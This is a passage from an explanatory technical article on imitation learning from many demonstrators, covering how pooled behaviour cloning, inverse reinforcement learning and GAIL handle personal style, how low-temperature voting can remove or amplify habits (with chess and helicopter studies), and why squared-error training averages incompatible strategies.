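# Separating Personal Style from Shared Task Intent in Demonstrations by Many People

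## How demonstrators differ, and what a learner can aim for

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of somebody performing it, rather than from hand-written rules or a score designed by a programmer. The people or programs whose behaviour is recorded are called demonstrators. Robots learn to grasp and assemble objects this way, and simulated cars learn to behave in traffic. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that much of the research assumes a single demonstrator who performs nearly as well as possible. But real collections can have many demonstrators. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes a collection of skilled work filmed with head-mounted cameras for training robots, with 12,227 contributors who recorded a median of 21.3 minutes each.

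When many people demonstrate the same task, they share a goal, called the task intent, but differ in many other ways. Style is any regular difference between demonstrators that the task does not require.

Suppose several people are recorded carrying a full cup of coffee across a kitchen to a counter, with a stool in the way. Some pass the stool on the left and others on the right, some walk faster than others, and a few tap the cup on the counter before setting it down. A robot that learns from these recordings has to choose a side, a speed, and whether to tap, but the recordings are not enough to determine which of these choices matter.

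### The basic mathematics

The usual model is a Markov decision process. A state $s$ is the situation at one moment (where the cup is, how full it is, where the stool stands), and an action $a$ is what the carrier does next. The probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward $r(s,a)$ measures how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In imitation learning, the reward is missing, and the learner has only trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions.

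Behaviour cloning treats the problem as ordinary prediction. From the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of recorded pairs it fits the policy's parameters $\theta$ so that the demonstrated actions become as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

This formula has no term for who was acting. The method's known weakness is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the learner to a state that no demonstrator visited, where its next prediction is worse.

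Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward that would explain the behaviour. The difficulty is that many rewards explain any behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which all actions are equally good. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by describing each trajectory $\tau$ with a list of feature counts $f_\tau$ (metres walked, drops spilled, taps) and making its probability grow exponentially with its total reward $\theta^\top f_\tau$. In a world without chance events,

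$$P(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\tau}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Fitting $\theta$ means maximising the probability of the demonstrations, and at the best fit the model's expected feature counts equal the demonstrators' average counts. Among all the distributions that match those averages, this one commits itself least to any particular path.

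Suppose every route comes in two versions, with and without a tap, and 30% of the recordings contain the tap. Matching the counts requires $e^{\theta_{\text{tap}}}/(1+e^{\theta_{\text{tap}}})=0.3$, so $\theta_{\text{tap}}=\ln(0.3/0.7)\approx-0.85$. The fitted reward treats this habit as a mild penalty that everybody sometimes accepts at random. It cannot represent the possibility that three people in ten always tap and the others never do, which fits the same 30%. A pooled reward can still predict well without describing any one driver. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one "collective utility function" to over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On average, the predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, against 72.4% for a model that always picks the fastest route.

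Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) skips the explicit reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, start from the occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_t\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$, which records how often a policy meets each state and takes each action there. They then set a classifier $D$ against the policy:

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\sum_{s,a}\Big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\log D(s,a)+\rho_E(s,a)\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big)-\lambda H(\pi)$$

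Here $\rho_E$ is the demonstrators' occupancy measure, $H$ measures how random the learner's policy is, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on that randomness. The classifier learns to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrated ones, and the policy learns to produce pairs that the classifier mistakes for demonstrated ones. With an optimal classifier, the sum measures, up to a constant, a distance between the learner's and the demonstrators' occupancy measures. In the experiments, the demonstrations for each task came from a program trained on that task's true cost, so the method was not tested on a mix of different demonstrators. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, observe that plain GAIL's objective does not reward separating the variations in its data. They add a latent code, an unobserved variable that is fed to the policy and meant to represent a style.

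### Five kinds of difference

A strategy is one of several workable ways of doing the task, such as passing the stool on the left. People often choose one without noticing. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) shows two people steering a robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg. One moved the arm across the table and then down to the nut, while the other moved it down first and then across. Such differences produce separate clusters of actions for the same situation, called modes.

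Demonstrators also differ in execution, which is how they carry out a strategy, including their speed, pauses, smoothness and posture. In *Watch, Learn, Assist* (2026), two demonstrators supplied the training data for a prosthetic hand. They differed in speed, in how they positioned the arm and approached the object, and in how they coordinated the prosthesis with the intact hand. One person's execution also changes between their first and last recordings. In *TRIP-Bag* (Myers, Yamsani and colleagues, 2026), ten novices operated a pair of robot arms, and their average completion times fell over ten trials.

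The tap on the counter is a habit, an action that a person repeats but that contributes nothing to the task. A convention is a way of acting common to a whole group, which other groups may not share. If everybody in one kitchen keeps left of the stool to avoid people coming back, recordings from that kitchen contain no variation on this point, and keeping left looks like part of the task. A learner would need recordings from another kitchen to discover that it is a convention. The Pittsburgh data have the same limit because all 25 drivers worked for one cab company, so whatever routes they favoured for reasons of their trade went into the collective utility.

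Finally, errors work against the demonstrator's own goal, with missed grasps and spilled coffee as obvious examples. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), demonstrations with excessive hesitation, repeated reorientation or a missing final action were less likely to work when the robot replayed them.

### Why the recording does not label them

A recording contains states and actions but not the demonstrator's purpose. The tap may be a habit, it may settle a loose lid, or it may be meant as a signal to the learner. *Showing versus Doing* (2026) compared people who simply did a task with people who were showing it to someone else. Those showing the task revisited places an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for those doing it, and the two groups collected about the same total reward. A data-cleaning step that removed such loops as mistakes would delete behavior that was meant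 to teach.

Differences caused by location can also look like personal style. In the study by Myers and colleagues, one task was to crack a toy egg between two robot arms, and each user brought the arms together in a different region. But that region also moved when a single user repeated the task in different locations. If each person records in only one place, researchers cannot tell from the data whether a difference comes from the person or the location.

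Slowness is also ambiguous, since a careful expert and a hesitant beginner may both pause before closing the gripper. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026) reports that disagreement between operators, operator skill and data density all varied together in its benchmarks. Separating them required scripted demonstrators, whose settings are known in a way that human operators' are not. In the scripted toy task, an operator passes a wall, picks up an object and carries it to a goal. Using six operators of mixed skill instead of one lowered success by 38 to 49 points, with 270 demonstrations in each case. The method under test still helped when operators passed the wall on opposite sides, because the operator's position already shows which side the path is on.

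Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour, so that the observed policy is $\pi=p(R)$. They show that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The tapper may value the tap and plan well, may be indifferent to it but have a planner that inserts taps regardless, or may dislike it and plan perversely. All three accounts predict the same recordings. Preferring the simplest account does not help, because the degenerate accounts are about as simple as any can be, and reversing the sign of both reward and planner adds almost no complexity.

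In statistical terms, the reward is not identifiable from behaviour alone, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine it without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this for a single policy that the observer knows perfectly. With several demonstrators, a learner can also assume that they all pursue the same task intent. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (Chen, Paleja and colleagues, 2020) builds on this assumption by splitting each demonstrator's reward into a shared part and a personal part. Comparing people shows that the cup can arrive without a tap, but it doesn't show whether the people who tap care about tapping.

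### Three aims

How much of this ambiguity matters depends on what the learner is for. If the aim is to do the task well, the robot should deliver a full cup. It can use either side of the stool and leave out the tap, and it should not copy the demonstrators' errors. The right measure is then task success, and the policy that predicts people most accurately may not be the one that succeeds most often. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, found that the policy with the lowest prediction error on held-out recordings performed worse than the best policy from the same training run.

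A second aim is to reproduce the behaviour of the whole population. If 30% of people tap, 30% of simulated people should tap, and simulated people should spill coffee as often as real people do. Developers of self-driving cars need this for the simulated traffic in which they test. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores a simulator by how probable it makes the logged human trajectories, over nine measures of realism. *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles* (2026) reviews traffic models including NeuralNDE, which calibrates how often safety-critical events occur to match real statistics.

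Matching the shares may still not be enough. If the people who pass on the left are also the ones who tap, a policy that sees only the current state can get both proportions right and still lose the connection, because nothing in the state at the counter indicates which way the carrier came. The simulated crowd then has the correct averages but includes combinations that no real person showed, such as passing on the left without tapping. Researchers have also not agreed on what counts as realistic. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists rival criteria: matching real traffic statistics, reacting plausibly to the tested car, and reproducing the logs or the thinking behind human driving. The first two can also conflict. According to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), the best models in the 2024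 Waymo challenge replicated logged trajectories closely but still fell short on reliability.

The third aim is to imitate one chosen person. The tap is then information, because a copy of someone who always taps should also tap. In *Teaching UAVs to Race* (2017), networks trained on individual drone pilots took on both the flying style and the proficiency of their trainers. They also flew more consistently than the pilots and tended to beat them over several laps. Whether that makes them better or worse copies depends on whether a pilot's mistakes count as part of the pilot's style, which the aim alone doesn't settle.

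### Three pilots and one flight plan

Most of these problems arose together in an early study, *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992), which recorded people in a flight simulator and built autopilots from the logs. According to *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001), three people each flew 30 times, following a strict seven-stage plan from take-off to landing, which produced about 90,000 recorded events. For each stage, the researchers trained four decision trees (nested if-then rules), one each for elevator, rollers, thrust and flaps.

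They did this separately for each pilot, because pilots could fly the same plan in different ways. A pilot can hold a steady altitude either by adjusting the throttle, since more speed gives more lift, or by continually correcting with the elevators, which pitch the nose up and down. Because thrust and elevator had separate trees, rules learned from a mixture of the two methods could make both corrections at once, or neither. The researchers also divided the control settings into ranges separately for each pilot, to respect differences in flying style.

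Later retellings overstate what Bain and Sammut reported. Chen and colleagues write that commercial line pilots varied so much on a set flight plan that it was more practical to learn from a single trajectory and disregard the rest. Bain and Sammut describe separating the pilots' data as a simplification of the learning task. They used the data of all three pilots and report no autopilot trained on the three together. Their study gives good reason to expect trouble from pooling the data, but it did not measure the effect of doing so.

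Later work has not quite filled the gap. Mandlekar and colleagues compared 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator with 300 from six operators of varying skill. On a task of placing a square nut on a rod, plain behaviour cloning succeeded 78.7% of the time with the single operator's data and 52.7% with the larger mixed set. But two of the six operators were beginners, so the datasets differ in skill as well as in the number of people. For contributor diversity, the evidence table in *HubEgo-100K* lists only an earlier dataset's design goal and the finding that mixed-skill data are harder to imitate at small scale. Cloning from one pilot also continues, as in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), which uses 30 recordings by a single Brazilian Air Force pilot.

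The 1992 autopilots did filter out some of their pilots' behaviour. The logs were full of spurious actions, caused by inconsistency and by corrections after lapses of attention. Pruning the decision trees, which cuts away branches that rest on little data, left rules that flew very smoothly. Bain and Sammut call this a "clean-up effect". It works on actions that a pilot takes only occasionally. If a pilot repeated a quirk on all 30 flights, plenty of data would support it and nothing in that pilot's own logs would contradict it.

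## When pooling many people removes personal habits

The simplest way to use recordings from many people is to combine them into one dataset and fit one policy to all of it. The fitted policy still includes personal habits, but some disappear when it turns its probabilities into an action. Whether a habit disappears depends mostly on how common it is.

### What a pooled policy learns

Suppose $k$ people supply the data, person $i$ acts according to a policy $\pi_i$, and $g(i\mid s)$ is the share of the recordings of state $s$ that come from person $i$. The recorded actions in that state then follow a mixture:

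$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} g(i\mid s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

Behaviour cloning minimises the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ over the recordings. In any one state, with plenty of data, that average equals

$$H(\bar\pi)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The first term is the randomness of the recorded actions, which training cannot change. The second measures how far the learner's policy is from the mixture, and it is zero only when the two are equal. So with enough data and a flexible enough network, the learner ends up with the weighted average of the demonstrators' policies.

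Suppose three of ten coffee carriers always tap the cup on the counter, the other seven never do, and everyone contributes the same number of demonstrations. A policy fitted to the pooled data gives tapping a probability of 0.3, so a robot that samples its actions at random from that policy taps on 30% of its deliveries. So far, pooling has removed only the information about who taps.

Many systems sharpen the probabilities before drawing an action. They divide the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, by a temperature $T$. This is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

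$$\pi_T(a\mid s)=\frac{\bar\pi(a\mid s)^{1/T}}{\sum_{a'}\bar\pi(a'\mid s)^{1/T}}$$

At $T=0.5$, the tap's probability becomes $0.09/(0.09+0.49)$, or about 15.5%. At $T=0.25$, it is 3.3%. As $T$ approaches zero, only the most likely action remains, and the robot never taps.

Taking the likeliest action is a vote among the demonstrators, and its result depends on who took part. If each recruit has a 30% chance of being a tapper, a group of nine will contain at least five tappers with probability

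$$\sum_{j=5}^{9}\binom{9}{j}0.3^{\,j}\,0.7^{\,9-j}\approx 0.099$$

So about one such group in ten produces a robot that taps every time. With 25 recruits, the chance falls below 2%. For a habit that 60% of people have, adding recruits instead makes the robot more likely to learn it.

| Share of people with the habit | Sampling at $T=1$ | Sampling at $T=0.5$ | Vote of nine independent people | Likeliest action in the whole population |
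|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 15.5% | 9.9% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 73.3% | 100% |

Voting therefore suppresses rare habits and amplifies common ones, whether or not they help with the task. By default, robots often take the most probable action, which amounts to such a vote. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes this as the usual procedure for networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements.

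The amplification also appears in ordinary prediction systems. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) examined a model that labels photographs with an activity and the person doing it. Men made up 40.2% of the people serving in the training photographs, but 12.2% in the model's predictions.

Even a temperature of 1 doesn't guarantee that the output follows the model's probabilities. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied text generators that fill in blanked-out words over several steps. One common procedure draws a word for every blank and keeps the draws that were most probable, so a minority word is less likely to survive. In one model, the procedure multiplied the majority's odds by about 2.3, enough to cut a minority option's share from 40% to 22%. A developer who wants simulated people to tap as often as real people do has to check the sampling procedure as well as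 the fitted model.

### When the vote beats every voter

If habits and slips lower performance, a vote that removes them could make the learner better than the people it copies. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when this happens. In its setting, every demonstrator faces the same distribution of situations, and each situation goes to one demonstrator chosen uniformly at random. The learner has unlimited data and can represent any policy. A policy $\pi$ has average reward $R(\pi)$ over the test situations, and transcendence means that the learner's $R$ exceeds the best demonstrator's.

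Their Proposition 1 rules this out for ordinary sampling. Average reward is linear in the action probabilities, so

$$R(\bar\pi)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R(\pi_i)\le\max_i R(\pi_i)$$

A robot that samples from the pooled policy performs exactly as well as the average carrier. By Proposition 2, always taking the most likely action beats the best demonstrator if and only if sampling also does so at all temperatures up to some value below 1. *Transcendence* defines temperature by applying the exponential to probabilities instead of logits, so at temperature 0.5, the probability of a habit would change from 30% to 31%. This does not affect the proofs, which use only the limit as temperature approaches zero, where the two definitions agree.

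Proposition 3 concerns one demonstrator who usually takes the best action but sometimes picks uniformly at random from all actions. The best action is still the most likely one, so the vote recovers it unless the demonstrator always picks at random. Bain and Sammut saw the same kind of clean-up when pruning removed their pilots' occasional slips.

Human errors rarely spread evenly over all possible actions. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) contains a theorem with a looser requirement, for a learner that collects noisy action labels from an expert. Let $\alpha$ be the largest chance that a label is corrupted, and $\rho$ the largest share of the corruption that falls on any one action. The clean expert is recoverable if $(1+\rho)\alpha<1$, because the right action keeps a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, while no wrong action gets more than $\alpha\rho$ from the corruption.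 If the errors spread evenly over ten actions, $\alpha$ can be as high as 0.9. If they nearly all fall on the same action, as they do with a habit, $\alpha$ has to stay below about one half. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) explicitly assumes the same threshold, requiring expert behaviour to make up more than half of the pool.

Proposition 4 assumes several demonstrators with different knowledge. Each one acts perfectly in their own set of situations and uniformly at random everywhere else, and the test includes situations from at least two of these sets. With ten people and five possible actions, if only one person understands a situation, the right action gets $0.1+0.9\times0.2=0.28$ of the pooled probability and each wrong action gets 0.18, so one knowledgeable person is enough to make the right action the most likely.

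However, Proposition 4 depends heavily on the assumption that people who don't know what to do guess without any common tendency. If the nine others lean slightly towards the same wrong action, choosing it 30% of the time instead of 20%, that action gets 0.27 of the vote and the right one gets about 0.26, so the group chooses the wrong action.

Opposite habits are an easier case. Zhang and Malach (2024), in *Transcendence*, a blog post on the same work, illustrate it with two experts who are each wrong most of the time. In a kitchen version of this example, one person sets the cup to the left of the coaster 55% of the time and on it 45% of the time, while another sets it to the right 55% of the time and on it 45% of the time. A robot that copies either person's most likely action always misses the coaster. When both people's demonstrations are pooled, the cup is on the coaster in 45% of them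 and on each side in 27.5%, so a robot that copies the most likely action always sets the cup on the coaster.

### The chess test

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where results give an objective measure of skill. They drew on about a billion human games from lichess.org and trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the text of a game one character at a time. Each network trained only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500 on the Glicko-2 scale, where the average player is rated around 1500. The networks' input did not include the board position, the rules or the players' ratings.

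To rate a network, the researchers had it play 100 games against the chess program Stockfish at each of three levels. A network that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. The researchers varied the temperature from 0.001, which nearly always gives the most likely move, to 1.5.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above every player in their training data. A more detailed analysis in the same work puts the network capped at 1000 at about 1450. Both networks exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as Propositions 1 and 2 predict. The network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature and, according to Zhang and Malach, ended up near the level of its players.

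The improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the 1000-capped network and compared each move with 100 alternative draws at temperature 1, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning. The low temperature raised that chance by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. The network also chose Stockfish's preferred move more often, 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through scattered blunders, which a vote removes. Some of the difference between temperatures may arise because low temperature also suppresses the network's own prediction errors.

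Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. They argue that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. To test this, they measured the entropy of the moves people chose in the same position, divided by the maximum possible entropy for that number of legal moves. This ratio was highest in the data capped at 1000 and lowest in the data capped at 1500.

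That support is weak because it comes from comparing three datasets, and entropy rises with any disagreement, whether the moves are good or bad. The measure also covers only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which leaves out most of the middle game. All three networks finished near 1500, so the pattern would also be consistent with a limit on what a network of this size can do from move text alone.

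Chess also departs from the theory because most positions after about move 15 occur only once. The network cannot count several people's votes on such a position, so it has to generalise from similar ones. A robot with a camera has the same problem from the start, because no two images are identical. Any vote is therefore among demonstrations that the network represents as alike.

The nine Maia networks, an earlier set of chess programs, each learned from lichess players in a narrow rating band. Zhang and Malach report that the one trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 plays at around 1500. Its developers, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, compare playing it to facing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose idiosyncratic mistakes tend to average out (*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*). The networks still make blunders that many players share. In one position, the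 Maias below roughly the 1500 level predict a tempting but wrong pawn move because most people at those levels play it.

### When people contribute unequally

The theory so far weights every demonstrator equally in every situation. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and distinguishes three ways a learner can surpass its demonstrators.

Skill denoising is another name for the vote already described. It works only if the demonstrators cover the same situations, the test stays within those situations, and errors are uncorrelated. Abreu and colleagues tested it with a network of invented facts, such as who holds which occupation. Each simulated writer knew a fixed share of the facts and held a random false belief in place of each remaining fact. The researchers trained the language model GPT-2 on ten million paragraphs by these writers.

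With 100 writers who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. On a typical fact, about 20 writers gave the same true answer, while the other 80 gave many different false ones. At temperature 1, accuracy stayed close to the 20% that a single writer knew, as Proposition 1 implies. The improvement depends heavily on the number of writers. With five, about a third of the facts would be unknown to all of them ($0.8^5\approx0.33$), and one writer's false belief would make up a fifth of the data on that fact.

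Abreu and colleagues regard uncorrelated errors as the exception, since non-experts often share their misconceptions. Skill selection can still work in that case, if people contribute most where they are most competent. For two demonstrators $a$ and $b$, with $r_x$ the reward each earns on average in situation $x$, they prove that the learner can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

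This route needs no vote, but the person who is better in a situation must, on balance, also supply more of the recordings of it. Suppose one carrier always succeeds on stairs and succeeds half the time at doors, while the other does the reverse, and each supplies 80% of the recordings of the situation they handle better. If stairs and doors are equally common, each person succeeds 75% of the time. A robot that samples from the pooled policy succeeds $0.8\times1+0.2\times0.5=90\%$ of the time.

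In the matching experiment, the facts fell into 5,000 topics, and the researchers varied how strongly writers kept to topics they knew. The more strongly they did, the more accurate the model was. With enough writers, accuracy came close to perfect, even when each writer knew a tenth or a hundredth of the facts. In the third case, skill generalisation, the model combines facts from different writers to answer questions that none of them could. This adds knowledge to the pool and has little to do with removing habits. Accuracy there was much lower, at 34% compared with 20% for simple shortcuts, but it passed 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step.

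The researchers designed the simulated writers to be independent. The experiments show that pooling removes personal habits when the necessary conditions hold, but they don't show how often groups of real demonstrators meet those conditions.

### Averaging whole paths

A vote makes sense for separate options such as tapping or not tapping, but the natural way to pool continuous data, such as a helicopter's position, is to average them. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) did this for model helicopter aerobatics in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, after dealing with two problems. Demonstrations run at different speeds, so the tenth second of one flight may correspond to the eleventh of another. Also, an average of several physically possible flights may itself be impossible to fly.

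Their solution treats every demonstration as a noisy, time-warped copy of one hidden path that the pilot intended. If $z_t$ is the intended state and control input at time $t$, measurement $j$ of flight $k$ is

$$y^k_j=z_{\tau^k_j}+\delta^k_j+\omega^k_j$$

where $\tau^k_j$ is the moment of the intended path to which the measurement belongs, $\delta^k_j$ is a slow drift in position, and $\omega^k_j$ is random noise. The intended path must also follow a model of the helicopter's physics, $z_{t+1}=f(z_t)+\beta_t+\text{noise}$, in which $\beta_t$ corrects errors that the rough model $f$ makes consistently at that stage of the manoeuvre.

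The algorithm has to find both the intended path and the time alignment, and each would be easy to compute if the other were known, so it alternates between them. It first holds the alignment fixed and estimates the path with a Kalman smoother, which combines noisy measurements with a model of motion. In this step it also updates its estimates of the size of each noise source. It then holds the path fixed and uses dynamic time warping to find the best alignment of each flight with that path. The new alignment leads to a better path, and the two steps repeat.

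The model has a separate drift term because a helicopter that has wandered to one side will still be there a moment later. Independent noise explains such errors badly, and without the drift term they would distort the estimated path. The researchers also added advice from the pilot, for example that a flip should stay in one place and that a loop should lie in a vertical plane.

The inferred loops were rounder and more consistent than the ones the pilot had flown. The helicopter performed a tic-toc, in which it swings like an upside-down pendulum, on the first attempt and better than in the demonstrations. The researchers' hand-designed path for this manoeuvre had failed repeatedly. In its first complete airshow, the helicopter was typically 3.29 metres from the intended path. This distance fell to 1.75 metres after the researchers used the helicopter's flight data to refine the physics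 model.

All the demonstrations, however, came from one person. Coates and colleagues refer throughout to a single expert pilot, and their acknowledgements thank Garett Oku for flying the helicopter. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) report in a longer account, *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, that the pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times and that they kept roughly the five best flights. The study is therefore evidence that averaging removes one pilot's accidental variation after someone has discarded the poor attempts. Averaging five flights reduces independent errors to $1/\sqrt5$, or about 45%, of their original size. Like Bain and Sammut's pruning, it would not remove a habit that the pilot repeated on every flight.

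Averaging several people's demonstrations would treat a habit differently from a vote. If three of ten carriers hold the cup five centimetres higher than the rest, the average path is 1.5 centimetres higher than the usual one. Averaging reduces the habit to its share of the data but does not remove it unless other people deviate in the opposite direction.

### Three conditions for erasure

A vote over pooled data erases a habit when the habit appears in a minority of the recordings, people have it independently of one another, and the winning actions can be combined safely. None of the experiments above checks all three conditions for several people operating a robot. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026), which compares policies trained on single robot operators with policies trained on pooled groups, explains that such a test is hard to interpret because, at a fixed dataset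 size, pooling changes how many operators there are, which ones appear, and how many demonstrations each one gives.

Whether a habit is in the minority depends on how many recordings contain it, not how many people have it. If the three tappers each record 100 deliveries and the seven others record 20 each, 68% of the deliveries contain a tap and the robot will always tap. Giving each person equal total weight in training brings the share back to 30%. The share can also shift during a run if the policy's input includes its own earlier actions. Once a robot that samples at temperature 1 has tapped its first cup, the only recordings that match its history come from tappers, so it will tap the second cup as well. If everyone taps, pooling cannot remove the habit, because no recordings lack it.

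Independence matters because a small group has to represent a larger population. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) note in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that people who decide separately may still make correlated choices, because they rely on similar information or process it in similar ways. Demonstrators who learned from the same instructor are a plausible example. If half of all groups of nine copy their instructor, and 30% of instructors tap, the chance of a tapping majority rises from 9.9% for independent demonstrators to about 20%. If every group copies its instructor, the chance is 30%, and nine demonstrators provide no more information than one.

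Majority choices can be unsafe in combination even when each is sensible on its own. Suppose a third of carriers fill the cup to the brim, leave the lid off and walk slowly. Another third fill it to the brim, put the lid on and walk fast, and the rest fill it halfway, leave the lid off and walk fast. Nobody spills. But two thirds fill to the brim, two thirds leave the lid off and two thirds walk fast, so a robot that follows the majority on each choice will do all three if its camera shows neither the coffee nor the lid. Averaging is riskier still, because the midpoint between a path to the left of the stool and a path to its right runs into the stool.

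## When pooling many people blends incompatible strategies

If some people steer left around a stool and others steer right, the average of their routes runs into the stool. The usual way of training on continuous quantities such as steering produces this kind of average.

### Why squared error produces the average action

With a flexible enough network, behaviour cloning recovers the mixture of the demonstrators' policies. Many robot policies lack that flexibility. They output a single action, such as a steering value or a list of joint angles, and training reduces the squared difference between this output and the recorded action. If the actions recorded in one state have mean $\mu$ and the network outputs $c$, the expected loss is

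$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-c)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(a-\mu)^2\big]+2(\mu-c)\,\mathbb{E}[a-\mu]+(\mu-c)^2=\mathrm{Var}(a)+(\mu-c)^2$$

The middle term is zero because deviations from a mean cancel out. The variance does not depend on the network, so the loss is smallest when $c=\mu$, the conditional mean, which is the average of the actions recorded in that state.

Suppose half of the coffee carriers steer at −1 to pass the stool on the left, and half steer at +1 to pass it on the right. Steering at 0 is always off by 1, so its expected squared loss is 1. Steering at −1 is exactly right half the time and off by 2 otherwise, so its expected loss is $(0+4)/2=2$, and the loss for +1 is the same. Training therefore favours steering at 0, which leads into the stool, over either route that people took.

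An uneven split shifts the output, but may not shift it far enough to avoid the stool. If 70% of people pass on the left, the output with the lowest loss is −0.4, with a loss of 0.84, compared with 1.2 for the majority's value of −1. If the stool blocks every steering value from −0.5 to 0.5, the robot still hits it. More recordings don't prevent this, because they only make the estimate of the average more precise.

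Penalising the absolute difference instead makes the network predict the median. With the 70/30 split the median is −1, so the robot copies the majority. With an even split, every value from −1 to 1 has the same expected loss, so the loss doesn't rule out the stool. Letting the network predict the spread as well doesn't help much. A single bell curve fitted to the even split has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its most probable value and 38% of its draws fall in the blocked range.

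The same problem can arise with a robot arm's joint angles. Mazza, Datres and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that an arm can often reach the same position with several quite different sets of joint angles. Averaging these sets can give a posture that matches none of them.

### Losses that cover every strategy and losses that settle on one

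Squared error is equivalent to maximum likelihood for a bell curve of fixed width, so it minimises the same divergence as ordinary behaviour cloning, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi)$, over a very restricted set of policies. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, argue that in such cases it matters which way round the divergence goes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi\|\pi)=\sum_a\bar\pi(a)\log\frac{\bar\pi(a)}{\pi(a)},\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\bar\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\bar\pi(a)}$$

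The forward version, on the left, averages over what the demonstrators did. It becomes infinite if the learner rules out anything they did, but it has no separate penalty for actions that nobody took. The reverse version averages over what the learner does. It becomes infinite if the learner does something that no demonstrator did, but it can stay low when the learner leaves out some of their strategies.

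Ke and colleagues illustrate this with a small problem in which the learner must choose from a few fixed policies. In a kitchen version, people go left and right around a stool equally often. The robot can either always go left or follow a sloppy policy that goes left 30% of the time, goes right 30% and hits the stool 40%.

| Policy | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
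|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | infinite | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Left 30%, right 30%, stool 40% | 0.51 | infinite | 0.16 |

Only the reverse divergence selects the safe policy. Apart from its randomness term, plain GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. That divergence narrowly favours the sloppy policy here, but it would favour always passing left if the sloppy policy hit the stool 80% of the time.

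The reverse divergence is harder to use than the forward one, which needs only recorded actions. It requires running the learner and estimating how likely the demonstrators were to act as it did. The strategy the learner settles on also depends on where training starts as well as on how common each strategy is, so it is not reliably the most common one. Ke and colleagues provide limited evidence for larger problems, because the demonstrations in their simulated walking and reaching tasks came from a trained program with only one strategy, and they had to mix some of the true reward into training to get reliable results.

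### Blends across time

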